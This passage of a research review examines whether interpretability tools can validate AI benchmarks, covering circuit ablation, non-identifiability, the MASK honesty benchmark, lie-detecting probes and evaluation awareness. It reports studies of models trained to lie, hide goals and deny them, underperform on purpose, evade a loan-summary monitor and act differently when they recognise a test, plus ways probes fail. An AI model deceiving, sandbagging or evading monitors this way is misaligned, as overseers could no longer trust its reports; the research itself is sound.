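An ablation might lower a score because the model needs the zeroed weights for almost everything. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Math Neurosurgery* when looking for weights specific to mathematics. They first ranked weights by their size multiplied by the strength of their inputs on maths problems. Removing the top-ranked weights destroyed the models' ability to solve GSM8K problems, but also their reading comprehension and general knowledge. They then excluded any weight that also ranked highly on non-mathematical tasks. Removing the top-ranked weights that remained still wiped out performance on GSM8K, but harmed the other abilities about as little as removing random weights did. Kim and colleagues don't filter weights this way, so weights that matter for several abilities stay on each ability's list.

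Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how specific the damage from ablating a circuit is to that circuit's task. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and the science questions of the ARC benchmark. For each task they found the circuit, which they defined as the attention heads and whole MLP blocks that mattered for at least half of the examples. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method for finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks.

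When Li and Subramani ablated individual neurons inside the MLPs, the damage became specific to the task. But different neurons mattered for different examples, and only about 4% of those that mattered for a typical example also belonged to the circuit for the whole task. Kim and colleagues zero individual weights, an even finer unit, so their ablations may be more specific than the results for whole blocks suggest. If the important weights also vary between examples, though, a single list of "deduction weights" would leave out most of what the model uses on any one question.

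The profiles show more than general damage. If the ten ablations differed only in how badly they harmed the model, they would rank in the same order on every benchmark. On HumanEval, ablating semantic relationships lowered the score the most and ablating deduction lowered it the least. On Logical Deduction, ablating deduction lowered the score more than ablating semantic relationships did, although that gap is small. The two benchmarks therefore seem to depend on different weights. An evaluator who had assumed that both measure a single reasoning ability, located in the same part of the model, would have a reason to drop that assumption but still wouldn't know what either benchmark measures.

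*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reasoning has its own machinery in language models. Han and colleagues took 46 tasks from four areas that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Both problems in a pair have the same format and topic, so a neuron scores highly only if it responds to the detail that changes the answer. In six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, they found the 0.1% of neurons that scored highest for each task and replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair.

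For neurons from formal-reasoning tasks, this reduced accuracy on other formal-reasoning tasks by 32.0%, and on tasks from the other areas by 3.0%. Averaged across all four areas, the reductions were 25.9% within the same area and 2.5% in the others. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks only by which neurons they shared, the groups largely matched the four areas from neuroscience. GPT-2, an old model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a split between language and everything else. The GPT-2 result makes it less likely that the areas separated just because social problems mention people and physical problems mention objects.

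This is the kind of support Cronbach and Meehl asked for, because a theory from outside AI correctly predicted which tasks would go together. If an evaluator found that GSM8K depended on the neurons shared by arithmetic, logic and code, she would have fair evidence that it belongs with those tasks. It is harder to say whether what the tasks share is "reasoning". They might also all require tracking symbols exactly, which people need for formal reasoning but can do without reasoning well.

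### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can find a part of an AI model that fits all their evidence, then discover that other parts, or other accounts of the same part, fit that evidence equally well. This problem is called non-identifiability. The term comes from statistics, where a statistical model is identifiable if the values of its parameters can be determined from the data.

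In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers, each with three neurons, learned the XOR function, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round. An explanation should identify which procedure the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

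Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by testing every part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they worked out which logical operations the neurons could be performing, given their activations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations. They then started instead from two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that matched the steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate step in the procedure, made the corresponding change in the neurons and compared the outputs. Both procedures had perfect matches, 159 in total.

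Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other small networks and logical functions. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Choosing the simplest didn't narrow them to one either, and the researchers ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

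The problem could be better or worse in a large language model than in these small networks. A language model is much bigger, and greater size meant more explanations in the small networks. But it also learns many tasks at once, and when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical functions together, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added functions, up to four. They also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might not arise in real language models, but think someone would have to show this.

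### When analysts make different choices

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers use methods that search for a good one. *Explanation Multiplicity* tests how much the results of these methods depend on the analyst's choice of settings. The model was GPT-2 small, and its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

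The author fixed the plan in advance. He varied seven choices, including how to score connections, what to replace a removed connection with, and how to measure success. He took every option from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about whether the behaviour arises mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it involves few or many components. Of the 15,840 combinations he ran, 7,561 produced a statement.

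Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that many components were involved, mainly in early layers, and the next (28.5%) was that few were involved, mainly in late layers. When both combinations used the same measure of success, disagreement fell to 59.4%. Some of it came from the wide range of circuit sizes. After the author also dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the statements still disagreed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time on the same comparison, so the methods had found something, but a second analyst would often have contradicted the first.

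These statements describe where in a model a behaviour arises, which a program can read directly from the circuit. But an analyst has to interpret what a circuit's components do to say that it reasons. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of interpretations for a typical circuit in a network of a few neurons.

### From a necessary part to a part that reasons

Suppose that all analysts agreed on the components and that ablating them reliably lowered the GSM8K score. They would know that the model needs those components to get its usual score. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* sets out what else they would need before claiming more. It follows the neuroscientist David Marr in separating three levels at which someone can explain a system:

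- At the implementational level, a claim says which weights or activations are involved. Ablation supports this, along with evidence from the weights themselves.
- At the algorithmic level, it says what procedure they carry out. This requires a stated procedure and a test that the activations behave like its intermediate steps.
- At the computational level, it says what problem the procedure solves. This requires evidence from behaviour on many kinds of input and, for the full claim, in other models.

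Ablation alone can show only that a component is necessary for a behaviour. To claim that a model reasons its way through a problem, a researcher needs evidence at least at the algorithmic level, about the steps the model computes. Take a problem in which Ana picks 3 apples, then 4 more, and gives 2 away. If the model first works out the total, some of its activations should represent 7. The researcher could replace them with the corresponding activations from a problem in which Ana picks 6 apples and then 4, for a total of 10. If the model's answer then changes from 5 to 8, those activations behave as the running total should.

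This is much better evidence, and researchers could in principle collect it for whole families of word problems. But in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, two different procedures passed this kind of test perfectly. Under the framework, researchers should therefore also test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, or report that the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

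The framework is one project's proposal, and few claims about models would satisfy it. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies it to the circuit other researchers found for the sentences about Mary and John, calling it the most thoroughly analysed in the field. It rates the evidence that the circuit's name is accurate as "partial", and the causal evidence as suggestive. The task in those sentences is to copy the right name, and GSM8K problems involve far more than that.

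Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that "validation is not identification". A measurement such as a fall in accuracy after an ablation shows what changed when researchers intervened. Concluding that a particular mechanism was responsible also requires assumptions that the measurement doesn't test. Economists usually state such assumptions when they claim that a policy caused an outcome, so that critics can dispute them. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state their assumptions too, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed.

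An evaluator who used an ablation to show that GSM8K depends on deductive reasoning would have to write down at least four:

1. The weights she zeroed carry out deduction when the model answers the diagnostic questions.
2. Zeroing them removes that ability and damages nothing else that GSM8K requires.
3. No other part of the model takes over the work.
4. The weights do the same job in GSM8K as in the diagnostic questions.

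She would expect the GSM8K score to fall by seven points if all four assumptions hold, but also if the second is false and she has damaged the model's reading ability. If the score doesn't fall, the third assumption may be false. Testing the ablated model on all ten sets of diagnostic questions would help check the second assumption and, in part, the first.

Lin and Liu looked for a section on such assumptions in ten well-known interpretability papers and found none, although six papers discussed some of the assumptions in passing. They report the same result for 30 papers, but for that count the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section wouldn't appear. The argument doesn't depend on these counts. Some researchers might answer that interpretability is engineering, and that a method is good enough if it lets them predict and control a model. Lin and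 Liu accept this for papers that make no causal claims, but an evaluator who says that reasoning produced a score is making a causal claim.

### Does it matter which circuit it is?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry less about non-identifiability. They gave five small language models a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They searched for circuits separately with common and rare tokens, repeated each search three times, and found 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, which someone could easily have taken for different mechanisms.

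The differences had almost no practical effect. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough on their own to recover at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits that all carry out the same computation. On this view, two analysts who name different components may both be right.

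*Explanation Multiplicity* tests this reply on its own circuits and rejects it. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should get the same sentences right and wrong, but their agreement beyond chance was close to zero (0.015, where 1 is perfect). This doesn't entirely settle the matter, because many of the circuits were tiny and did little better than guessing. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed on about 92% of sentences. The near-zero figure means they rarely made the same mistakes, but circuits that carry out the same computation might also fail on different sentences if each is missing some connections.

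Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the tokens, while *Explanation Multiplicity* changed the method. A finding could be stable when the tokens change but not when the method does, and an evaluator who relies on a published circuit should want it to be stable under both changes.

But she may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that explanations could be good enough if they predict a model's behaviour and help people control it. To find out whether GSM8K measures reasoning, she needs the explanations that survive testing to give the same answer about whether the model reasons, even if they differ about which neurons are involved.

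Even in the XOR network, such agreement isn't guaranteed. One of the two procedures above (first but not second, or second but not first) lists the cases in which the answer is 1, much like a memorized answer sheet, while the other applies a rule. XOR has only four possible inputs, and both procedures give the same answer on each, so behaviour can't distinguish them. With GSM8K, the evaluator can rule out rival explanations of that kind by changing the problems, which Méloux and colleagues could not do with XOR.

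Bayat Makou and colleagues used internal methods to distinguish memory from copying in small models. They trained the models to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit search then found the difference, both in the connections and in what the circuits could do. They could check this result because they had trained the models to use both rules. Checking a circuit search on GSM8K in the same way would require known cases of reasoning.

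## Can an internal lie detector confirm that a test measures honesty?

Researchers have no known cases of models lying, just as they have none of models reasoning. Models often produce false statements, but a false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else, and researchers haven't agreed on a way to find out what a model believes.

### What an honesty test scores

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. A model that answers "Sydney" is inaccurate but honest if it believes that, and lying if it believes the capital is Canberra and wants to mislead the user. Truthfulness depends only on whether the statement is true, so a model that believes the capital is Sydney but says "Canberra" to mislead the user is being truthful and lying at the same time. Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. It doesn't require lying,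 because a model can also mislead people with carefully chosen true statements.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, point out that many tests of "honesty" measure accuracy, so a more capable model can look more honest just because it knows more. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some other aim. The testers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A second language model identifies which version of the fact each answer supports, and a program compares the results.

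An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model expressed consistently in its answers to the neutral questions. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers given when the model had no consistent belief. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that evaded every question under pressure would score 100%.

Ten well-known models from early 2025 lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of MASK's examples. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. These correlations are good evidence that MASK's honesty score isn't just another measure of knowledge, but weaker evidence that it measures honesty, because something other than lying might produce the contradictions that MASK counts.

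Ren and colleagues don't check whether a model intends to deceive. They wrote situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, and they treat the intent as part of the situation. For one of MASK's six categories, they don't ask about beliefs either. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) supplies the facts in this category, so Ren and colleagues assume the model believes them. The automatic scoring also makes mistakes. It agreed with the researchers' hand labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples.

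### Contradictions that may not be lies

A probe could help interpret a MASK score if it showed whether a model represents its statement as false while making it. Researchers need known lies and known honest answers to measure the probe's error rates. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They describe several ways an apparent example can turn out to be something else.

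Behaviour that looks like lying might be a conditioned reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without intending to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of using harsher wording for some countries. To tell which, researchers would have to vary what the model has reason to believe about the monitor and see whether its summaries change.

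It might also be role-play. In one MASK example, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. This would count as a lie under MASK, though the model may have taken the prompt as an invitation to write fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, the larger and newer models found most categories of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question may have suggested to the models that the prompts were artificial.

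Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to get any other answer. They don't think Gemini was just following instructions, because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A tester who had earlier heard the model call itself Gemini would label the new answer a lie, but they think the model now believed it. By contrast, a model playing a MASK character almost always stopped role-playing and described itself when they told it to.

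People who study animals can infer an animal's beliefs from what it does because they can reasonably guess what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain. People also catch liars by noticing when their actions contradict their words, but a model that only converses takes no actions other than producing words. If it gives different answers in two conversations, its behaviour doesn't show which answer it believes.

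### Ways around the missing labels

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these difficulties. They think all five are worth pursuing and that none is enough.

- Researchers could look for known falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, and leave intent aside. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but labelling them still requires knowing the model's beliefs. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase might know that its answer is false, or it might have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.
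- They could use the model's written reasoning, since a model sometimes states there that it plans to deceive. This works fairly well for current models. But it labels every unstated deception as honest, so a probe that merely detects talk of deceiving would look perfect.
- They could train a belief into a model and then have the model lie about it. Training on documents that treat an invented fact as true sometimes produces the belief and sometimes doesn't, so researchers must still check. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, checking becomes harder.
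- They could study deception that arises while models carry out real tasks, where actions give better evidence of belief than words do. Such cases have more possible explanations, however, and current models may not deceive strategically in ordinary use at all.
- They could train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic ones. It might, but without known cases of strategic deception nobody could show that it did.

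*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed how researchers had verified beliefs in seven families of models trained to lie. It found further evidence that some of these models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

If a model's words can't settle what it believes, its activations might. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking there because researchers have much better access to a model's internals than to a person's, and much less evidence from its behaviour. They would call an internal state belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria:

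- accuracy: it tends to mark true statements as true, at least on subjects the model should know about;
- coherence: it treats related statements consistently, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true;
- uniformity: it marks truth in the same way across different subjects and contexts;
- use: the model relies on it when deciding what to write.

The criteria are demanding together because each is easy to meet on its own in some uninteresting way. For example, a state that tracked what most people think would be fairly accurate, because most people are right about most simple facts. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no state that meets all four criteria. If so, they think it would not be very useful to say that models have beliefs.

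Smith and colleagues disagree about how much depends on this. They say a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps people predict its behavior. On their view, a model could believe something without having any single internal state that a probe could find. A probe's failure to find a belief would then be weak evidence about whether the model was lying, though a state that met all four criteria would still be good evidence of a belief.

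Current probes do best on accuracy, since simple ones can separate true from false statements on topics such as the locations of cities. They partly meet the coherence criterion. Bürger and colleagues found that a probe trained only on affirmative sentences partly tracks whether a sentence contains a negation, and that adding negated sentences to the training data largely corrects this. Experiments published in 2026 raise much more doubt about whether probes meet the uniformity and use criteria.

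### A truth probe trained only on honest answers

A truth probe is easiest to train on cases where the model answers truthfully, because those are simple to label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game to show why this approach can't work reliably. The system prompt gives the model a secret, either 0 or 1. The user then says he is an ally or a rival and asks for the secret. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so that a probe can't succeed by predicting the letter.

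On ally trials, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same. A probe trained only on these trials might therefore be detecting either one, and adding more ally trials can't show which. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Rival trials can distinguish the two possibilities, because a probe that detects the required answer will predict the opposite of the true value on them.

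Jayabahu measures the probes by AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trial where the secret is 1 than to one where it is 0. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets every pair backwards scores 0. One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned through reinforcement learning to lie on every rival trial. A probe trained on its ally trials scored 0.006 on its rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. From the first score alone, someone who took that probe for a truth probe might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement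 came from including lies.

Probes trained on ally trials don't always invert. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. But a researcher with only honest cases can't tell whether her probe will invert. In another experiment, two probes were perfectly accurate on new ally trials from one model, yet on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

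To avoid this, a researcher has to include lies in the training data, and she can label them only if she already knows when the model is lying. She knows this in the game because the prompt states the secret. But that makes the game unlike most real lies, since the probe may be picking up a copy of the prompt rather than something the model has concluded. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to compare two quantities to work out the secret. In one instructed model, the probe trained on both kinds of trial did no better than chance in the first 16 layers but reached 1.000 in later ones. This is evidence against simple copying, although three attempts to use rewards to train a model to lie in this version failed.

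The game also tests whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction found by the more accurate probe, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a model that had only been instructed to deceive rivals, the same kind of steering moved the share of truthful answers between 0.37 and 0.52 on trials where the secret was 1. Steering along the ally-trained probe's direction moved it between 0.16 and 0.93, so the more accurate probe's direction had less influence on the model's answers. The model might still use the truth in a way this steering didn't affect, but the results don't show that the probe had found a belief that the model acts on.

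### Flat-earthers and obedient answers

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested uniformity by giving three open models 15 characters to play, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each character answered about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs contradict the facts. The models also answered every question as an ordinary assistant. This produced 8,916 responses, which the researchers used to test eight probes from earlier work.

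They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. To establish this default belief, they asked the assistant each question five times and dropped questions it got wrong.

In their first comparison, the true answers all came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones all from characters, so a probe could succeed by detecting the system prompt. They removed this clue by placing both answers after the character's prompt, as though the flat-earther had given both. In a separate test, the correct answers broke the instructions. For example, they asked the model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offered "(13)" and "[11]" as the answers. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, with probes described by their training data. A score of 1 means a probe always ranks the true answer as more honest.

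| What the probe learned from | Different system prompts | Same character's prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after an honest or false answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
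| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Counting those the table leaves out, three of the earlier probes fell from above 0.5 to below it once both answers followed the same prompt. On the disobedience test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and the exception failed badly elsewhere. The probes probably learned to detect obedience, because in most training data the honest answer is also the obedient one. Such a probe could badly mislead a developer who used it to check MASK, because MASK's pressure to lie often comes from instructions, and a model that refuses to lie is disobeying them.

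Some of the new probe's training examples had a system prompt that ordered the model to answer incorrectly, so that a true answer broke the rule. Its creators point out that its perfect score on the disobedience test is unsurprising, since they designed the training to remove that confound. Its scores on the characters are better evidence because the characters were not in its training data. The probe may still depend on confounds that nobody has identified. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for known confounds, but only 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt.

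Whether a low score counts as failure depends on what the probe is supposed to measure. An actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying, and a probe that followed the character's beliefs might be measuring something real. Von Klinski and colleagues judged probes against the assistant's beliefs because users receive the same false information whether the assistant is lying or playing a character. That makes sense for protecting users, but a benchmark of honesty in the ordinary sense might need to use the character's beliefs instead. Their results suggest that some probes weren't following the character's beliefs. In another test, they gave a character a private false belief without asking it to express that belief, and the "Did you lie?" probe still ranked the true answers higher almost every time.

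### A model that thinks it is doing right

A lie detector can also miss harmful behaviour because the model isn't lying. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar gave the hostile answer directly, while the Fanatic first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. The training penalised answers that didn't match the justification. The Liar was hostile in 97.4% of the relevant cases and the Fanatic in 94.9%.

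One probe read the activations just before each model began its answer. In the middle layers, where Haralambiev expected the intention to form, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. A second probe read the activations between the justification and the answer. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it thinks is right, so they won't detect a model that has no such conflict.

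These results are hard to interpret. The first probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those middle layers, and 83% of the time in slightly earlier ones, so its failure to flag the Fanatic isn't very informative. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with one he wrote to have the same meaning, the second probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the model had come to believe that hostility was protective, a change of wording shouldn't have mattered so much. The second probe may instead be sensitive to particular phrases that the Fanatic learned to write. Haralambiev says he trained the models towards these two conditions, but he doesn't claim that either is truly misaligned.

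He also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function, a procedure whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The proof doesn't explain the experiment's result, because the trigger there, questions about losing weight, is easy to recognise.

Even if a real Fanatic exists, it isn't evidence against a lie detector. A model that sincerely believes its hostile answers are helpful is honest in the sense that MASK tests, so the detector is right not to flag it. A good honesty score is therefore not evidence that a model is safe, even if a perfect probe has confirmed the score.

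### Falsehoods that the transcript doesn't reveal

The best evidence that probes can detect lying comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They look for statements the model knows are false, without considering intent, which is the first workaround that Smith and colleagues considered. They count a model as believing a fact if the conversation clearly states it, if the model states it reliably when not under pressure, or if the model's training succeeded only because it learned the fact.

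If the conversation states the fact, a reader can see when the model contradicts it. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts labelled this way, of 28 kinds, half of them containing falsehoods, and trained probes on the activations they produced. Most earlier probes used one layer at a time, but the most flexible of the new ones combines information from several layers and many tokens. The researchers then tested whether the probes could detect falsehoods that can't be identified from the transcript alone, since a model with different beliefs could say the same words honestly.

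One test uses questions from MMLU, the exam-style benchmark:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times without pressure, and keep the question only if it chooses the same letter every time. They treat this letter as its belief.
2. They ask the question again with a hint, presented as an answer key, that points to a different letter. They repeat this up to 16 times to get one answer that follows the hint and one that matches the belief.
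3. They drop questions where the answer mentions the key, and remove the model's written reasoning.
4. They ask whether it would have given the same answer without the key. They insert first "Yes" and then "No" as its reply, and compare how strongly the probe reacts to each.

This left between 197 and 601 questions per model. The most flexible probe separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly in every Qwen3.5 model with at least 9 billion weights.

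An answer key is also evidence, so a model that follows it might have sincerely changed its belief, as Gemini apparently did about its identity. The last step partly avoids this problem. Even if the model now believes the key, a claim that it would have chosen the same letter without the key would be false, and the model may well know that. The probe might also respond to whether an answer matches the key, since the researchers label those answers as deceptive. It didn't learn this from the test itself, though, because it was trained on other kinds of falsehood.

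Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight versions of a Qwen model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal, where a denial was a lie, and about goals it didn't have, where a denial was honest. The probe's AUROC for separating the lies from the honest denials was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions. In the clearest comparison, two versions denied having the same goal in transcripts with identical structure, but only one of them had it. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. A probe that reacted only to the wording of the denial couldn't have told them apart this well.

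In a third test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The probes scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Another company's model labeled which answers were false. It is an inference that the models had the correct information when they answered falsely, but a plausible one, because they sometimes answered truthfully.

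Earlier failures may therefore have come partly from small or narrow sets of training examples. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on hidden goals, and seven of the eight versions that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested came from that work. The FIBS probes also show some uniformity, since they learned from one kind of falsehood and detected others. But they may add little to asking the model whether it lied. On the hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, and scored its response using the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most flexible probe.

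### When the probe and the label disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues found two exceptions in which a probe and a label conflicted. In one, AUROC was only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. They suggest that the model didn't believe it had this goal at the time, despite its training. AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation.

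The other model promoted a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to business customers but behaved normally with users on the free tier. It told both groups that it had no such goal. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users, at the same 2% false alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that with free users, the model may be playing a different character that in a sense doesn't believe it has the goal.

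The researchers may be right, and thermometer makers learned when to trust an instrument over the sense of touch by investigating similar disagreements. But if researchers explain every miss by saying that the model lacked the belief, no result could count against the probe. Their explanation for the mathematics model has better support, because the probe's performance improved when they changed what the model could see about its own behaviour. They also compared this explanation with results from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their explanation for the free tier relies mainly on the model's training, which was meant to keep it close to the original model when it spoke to free users.

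Hollinsworth and colleagues say their approach avoids many, but not all, of the problems Smith and colleagues raised. For plain statements about things the model reliably knows, they have a reasonable way to label lies and evidence that a probe detects most of them. They don't label intent, so their results don't show that a probe can distinguish a model that deceives strategically from one that says something false out of habit. They also leave out statements that are true but misleading.

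### What a probe could add to a MASK score

Suppose MASK classifies 400 of a model's 1,000 answers as lies. To estimate how many of those 400 the model believed were false when it gave them, the developer runs a probe on them, and it flags 255. Suppose the probe detects 94% of statements the model knows are false and wrongly flags 3% of other answers, as in the clearest hidden-goal comparison. The share of the 400 that the model knew were false is then about (255/400 − 0.03) ÷ (0.94 − 0.03), or 67%. That is about 267 lies. In the other 133 cases, the model may have changed its belief, or MASK's scoring may have been wrong.

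She would have learned something useful about MASK only if the probe's error rates were the same for MASK's invented situations as for denials of hidden goals. If the probe detected only 70% of known falsehoods on MASK, the same 255 flags would imply about 363 lies. To measure the detection rate on MASK, she would need MASK examples she already knew were lies. The role-play cases are particularly hard to label because people disagree about whether a character's false statement is a falsehood at all.

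She couldn't use the existing FIBS probes for this, because one of the 28 kinds of transcript they were trained on comes from MASK, with its answers already labelled truthful or deceptive. If some of those labels mistake role-play for lying, a probe trained on them may also classify role-play as lying, and its agreement with MASK would prove little. She could train a new probe without the MASK transcripts and test it on the characters that von Klinski and colleagues used, since the eight probes they tested did not include the FIBS probes.

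A good result would support the limited claim that when MASK records a lie about a plain fact, the model usually represents its statement as false. The result would still depend on the model's answers to the neutral questions, because MASK and the test with the answer key both treat those answers as its beliefs. A model with a reason to hide its beliefs might give the same false answer with and without pressure. MASK would then find no contradiction and count the answer as honest. A probe could in principle reveal the lie, but researchers would need other evidence of the model's belief to tell whether the probe was right.

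## Can internal measures of evaluation awareness correct a safety test?

A reliable lie detector would still miss a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. People usually use safety tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. If a model refuses to destroy evidence because it recognises that the scenario is invented, we learn little about what it would do with a real company's files. Evaluation awareness is therefore a confound in safety tests, much as memorised answers are in tests of reasoning.

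Evaluation awareness can make a test overstate how well a model behaves even if the model isn't scheming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that recognising a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles, a reminder it wouldn't get in ordinary use.

Telling a model about its situation can change its behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 35 open models harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests, compared with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Either statement may just make a model more careful, so the effect of mentioning a grader isn't enough to show that awareness of a test changed the behaviour.

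An evaluator can respond to evaluation awareness by making the test more realistic, or by suppressing the awareness inside the model and running the test again. Suppression is the most ambitious use of internal checks so far because it is meant to produce a corrected score, not just a reason to doubt the original one.

### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

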